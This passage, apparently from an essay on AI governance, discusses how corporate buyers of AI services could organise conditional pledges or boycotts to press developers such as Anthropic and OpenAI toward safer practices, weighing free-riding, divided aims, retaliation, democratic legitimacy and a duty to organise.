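Even with a conditional pledge, which removes the fear of acting alone, buyers may be tempted to let others do the work. If 12% of Anthropic's customers by revenue are ready to sign and the threshold is 10%, a firm providing 0.03% of revenue can stay out and still benefit from any safer practices the signatories secure. It might also get cheaper access to the computing capacity they give up. The fast-food chain Wendy's has long stayed out of the Fair Food Program while its main competitors pay the extra cent or so per pound. Organisers can respond by publishing the names of large companies that decline, or by sharing any evaluation reports the signatories obtain only with those who signed.

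Members may also want different things. The forum proposal *OpenAI Boycott Revisit* suggests a "modular petition", in which each person chooses which changes would end their boycott. This would attract more people but let the developer divide them. Suppose signatories providing 4% of the developer's revenue want independent tests, 3% want a ban on surveillance and 3% want slower development. By agreeing to the tests, the developer could reduce the group to 6%, below the 10% threshold.

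From the start, people could join the QuitGPT boycott with different goals. Its website presents the boycott mainly as a warning to companies that help the immigration agency. Someone who joined because of catastrophic risk might be disappointed if OpenAI dropped the agency as a customer, regained its subscribers and released its next model sooner. Buyers may also have no acceptable supplier to switch to. In an interview with The New Arab about military AI, Davidovic doubted that any public AI platform was fully ethical.

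Organisers risk retaliation. In *Raving Against the Machine*, one told psstpsst that hackers had taken down QuitGPT's website three or four times, though nobody has shown who did it. In 2024 the social media company X sued an advertisers' group that set standards for where its members' advertisements could appear, accusing it of organising a boycott. The group closed within days, saying the case had drained its resources.

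AI developers could punish customers less openly, by ending a discount or delaying access to a new model. A large bank could threaten to move to a competitor, but a small firm might have no effective way to respond. Keeping signatories' names secret until the pledge takes effect would protect small firms while they are weakest.

### Who gave customers this power?

Organised shoppers can change how a company treats millions of people, though nobody elected them. In *Is Ethical Consumerism an Impermissible Form of Vigilantism?* (2012), the philosopher Waheed Hussain objects that they may bypass the democratic process. A group with enough money could just as easily pressure pharmacies to stop selling contraceptives. Hussain accepts such campaigns only under conditions similar to those for making laws. For example, organisers must respect basic liberties, appeal to a reasonable idea of the common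 good, and treat their campaign as a step towards legislation.

Christian Barry and Kate MacDonald reply in *Ethical Consumerism: A Defense of Market Vigilantism* (2018) that these conditions are too strict. They argue that consumers may sometimes use their buying power against a serious wrong without consulting everyone affected, especially where political institutions have failed to stop it. That describes frontier AI fairly well, since the danger reaches people all over the world, most of whom cannot vote in the United States, and the White House accord on AI safety is voluntary.

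However, Hussain's worry applies more strongly to companies than to shoppers. If Anthropic's five largest customers told it how to build AI, they would be making public policy in private, and they might choose rules that suited them. Buyers can also use their power to weaken protections, as the Pentagon's attempt to remove Anthropic's restrictions shows.

Buyers can more easily justify asking a developer to publish its test results than asking it to stop training a particular model, because published results give voters and lawmakers information to use as they like, while stopping the training makes the decision for them. A group of buyers could also make its demands easier to justify by publishing them in draft, inviting comments from people outside the industry, and agreeing to disband once a law covers the same issues. Public agencies have an advantage because they answer to elected officials.

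### Is there a duty to organise?

If every buyer concludes, as a small firm might, that it has no duty to act until somebody else starts a pledge, nobody will start one. The philosopher Virginia Held considered a similar case in 1970, in which strangers in a subway car watch one passenger attack another. They could easily stop the attacker together, but none could safely do it alone. She argued that the group can be to blame for failing to organise itself when it is obvious what it should do.

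Hassoun defends a related duty for consumers. She argues that where no law deals with the problem, affluent people must buy ethically if they can make a real difference together, even if none of them can alone. She adds that hope can help people trust others to do their part. If the same reasoning applies to companies, being too small to make a difference alone is a poor excuse for refusing to sign a reasonable existing pledge.

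Starting a buyers' organisation is a larger demand than joining one, and AI buyers have a better excuse for not acting than Held's passengers. The buyers don't know one another, they disagree about the danger, and it isn't obvious which safety practices they should ask for. A buyer therefore has a duty to find out whether others would join before it has any duty to build an organisation. Finding out may take only a few phone calls or a question at a trade association's next meeting.

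If others are interested, the largest buyers should do most of the work, because they have lawyers and developers listen to them. Running a pledge might cost $2 million a year for an administrator, legal advice and a few technical experts. If the 250 or so customers that spend more than $10 million with Anthropic split this equally, each would pay $8,000, less than 0.1% of what it spends on Claude. A translation agency with a $200,000 bill could reasonably sign the pledge and contribute nothing else.
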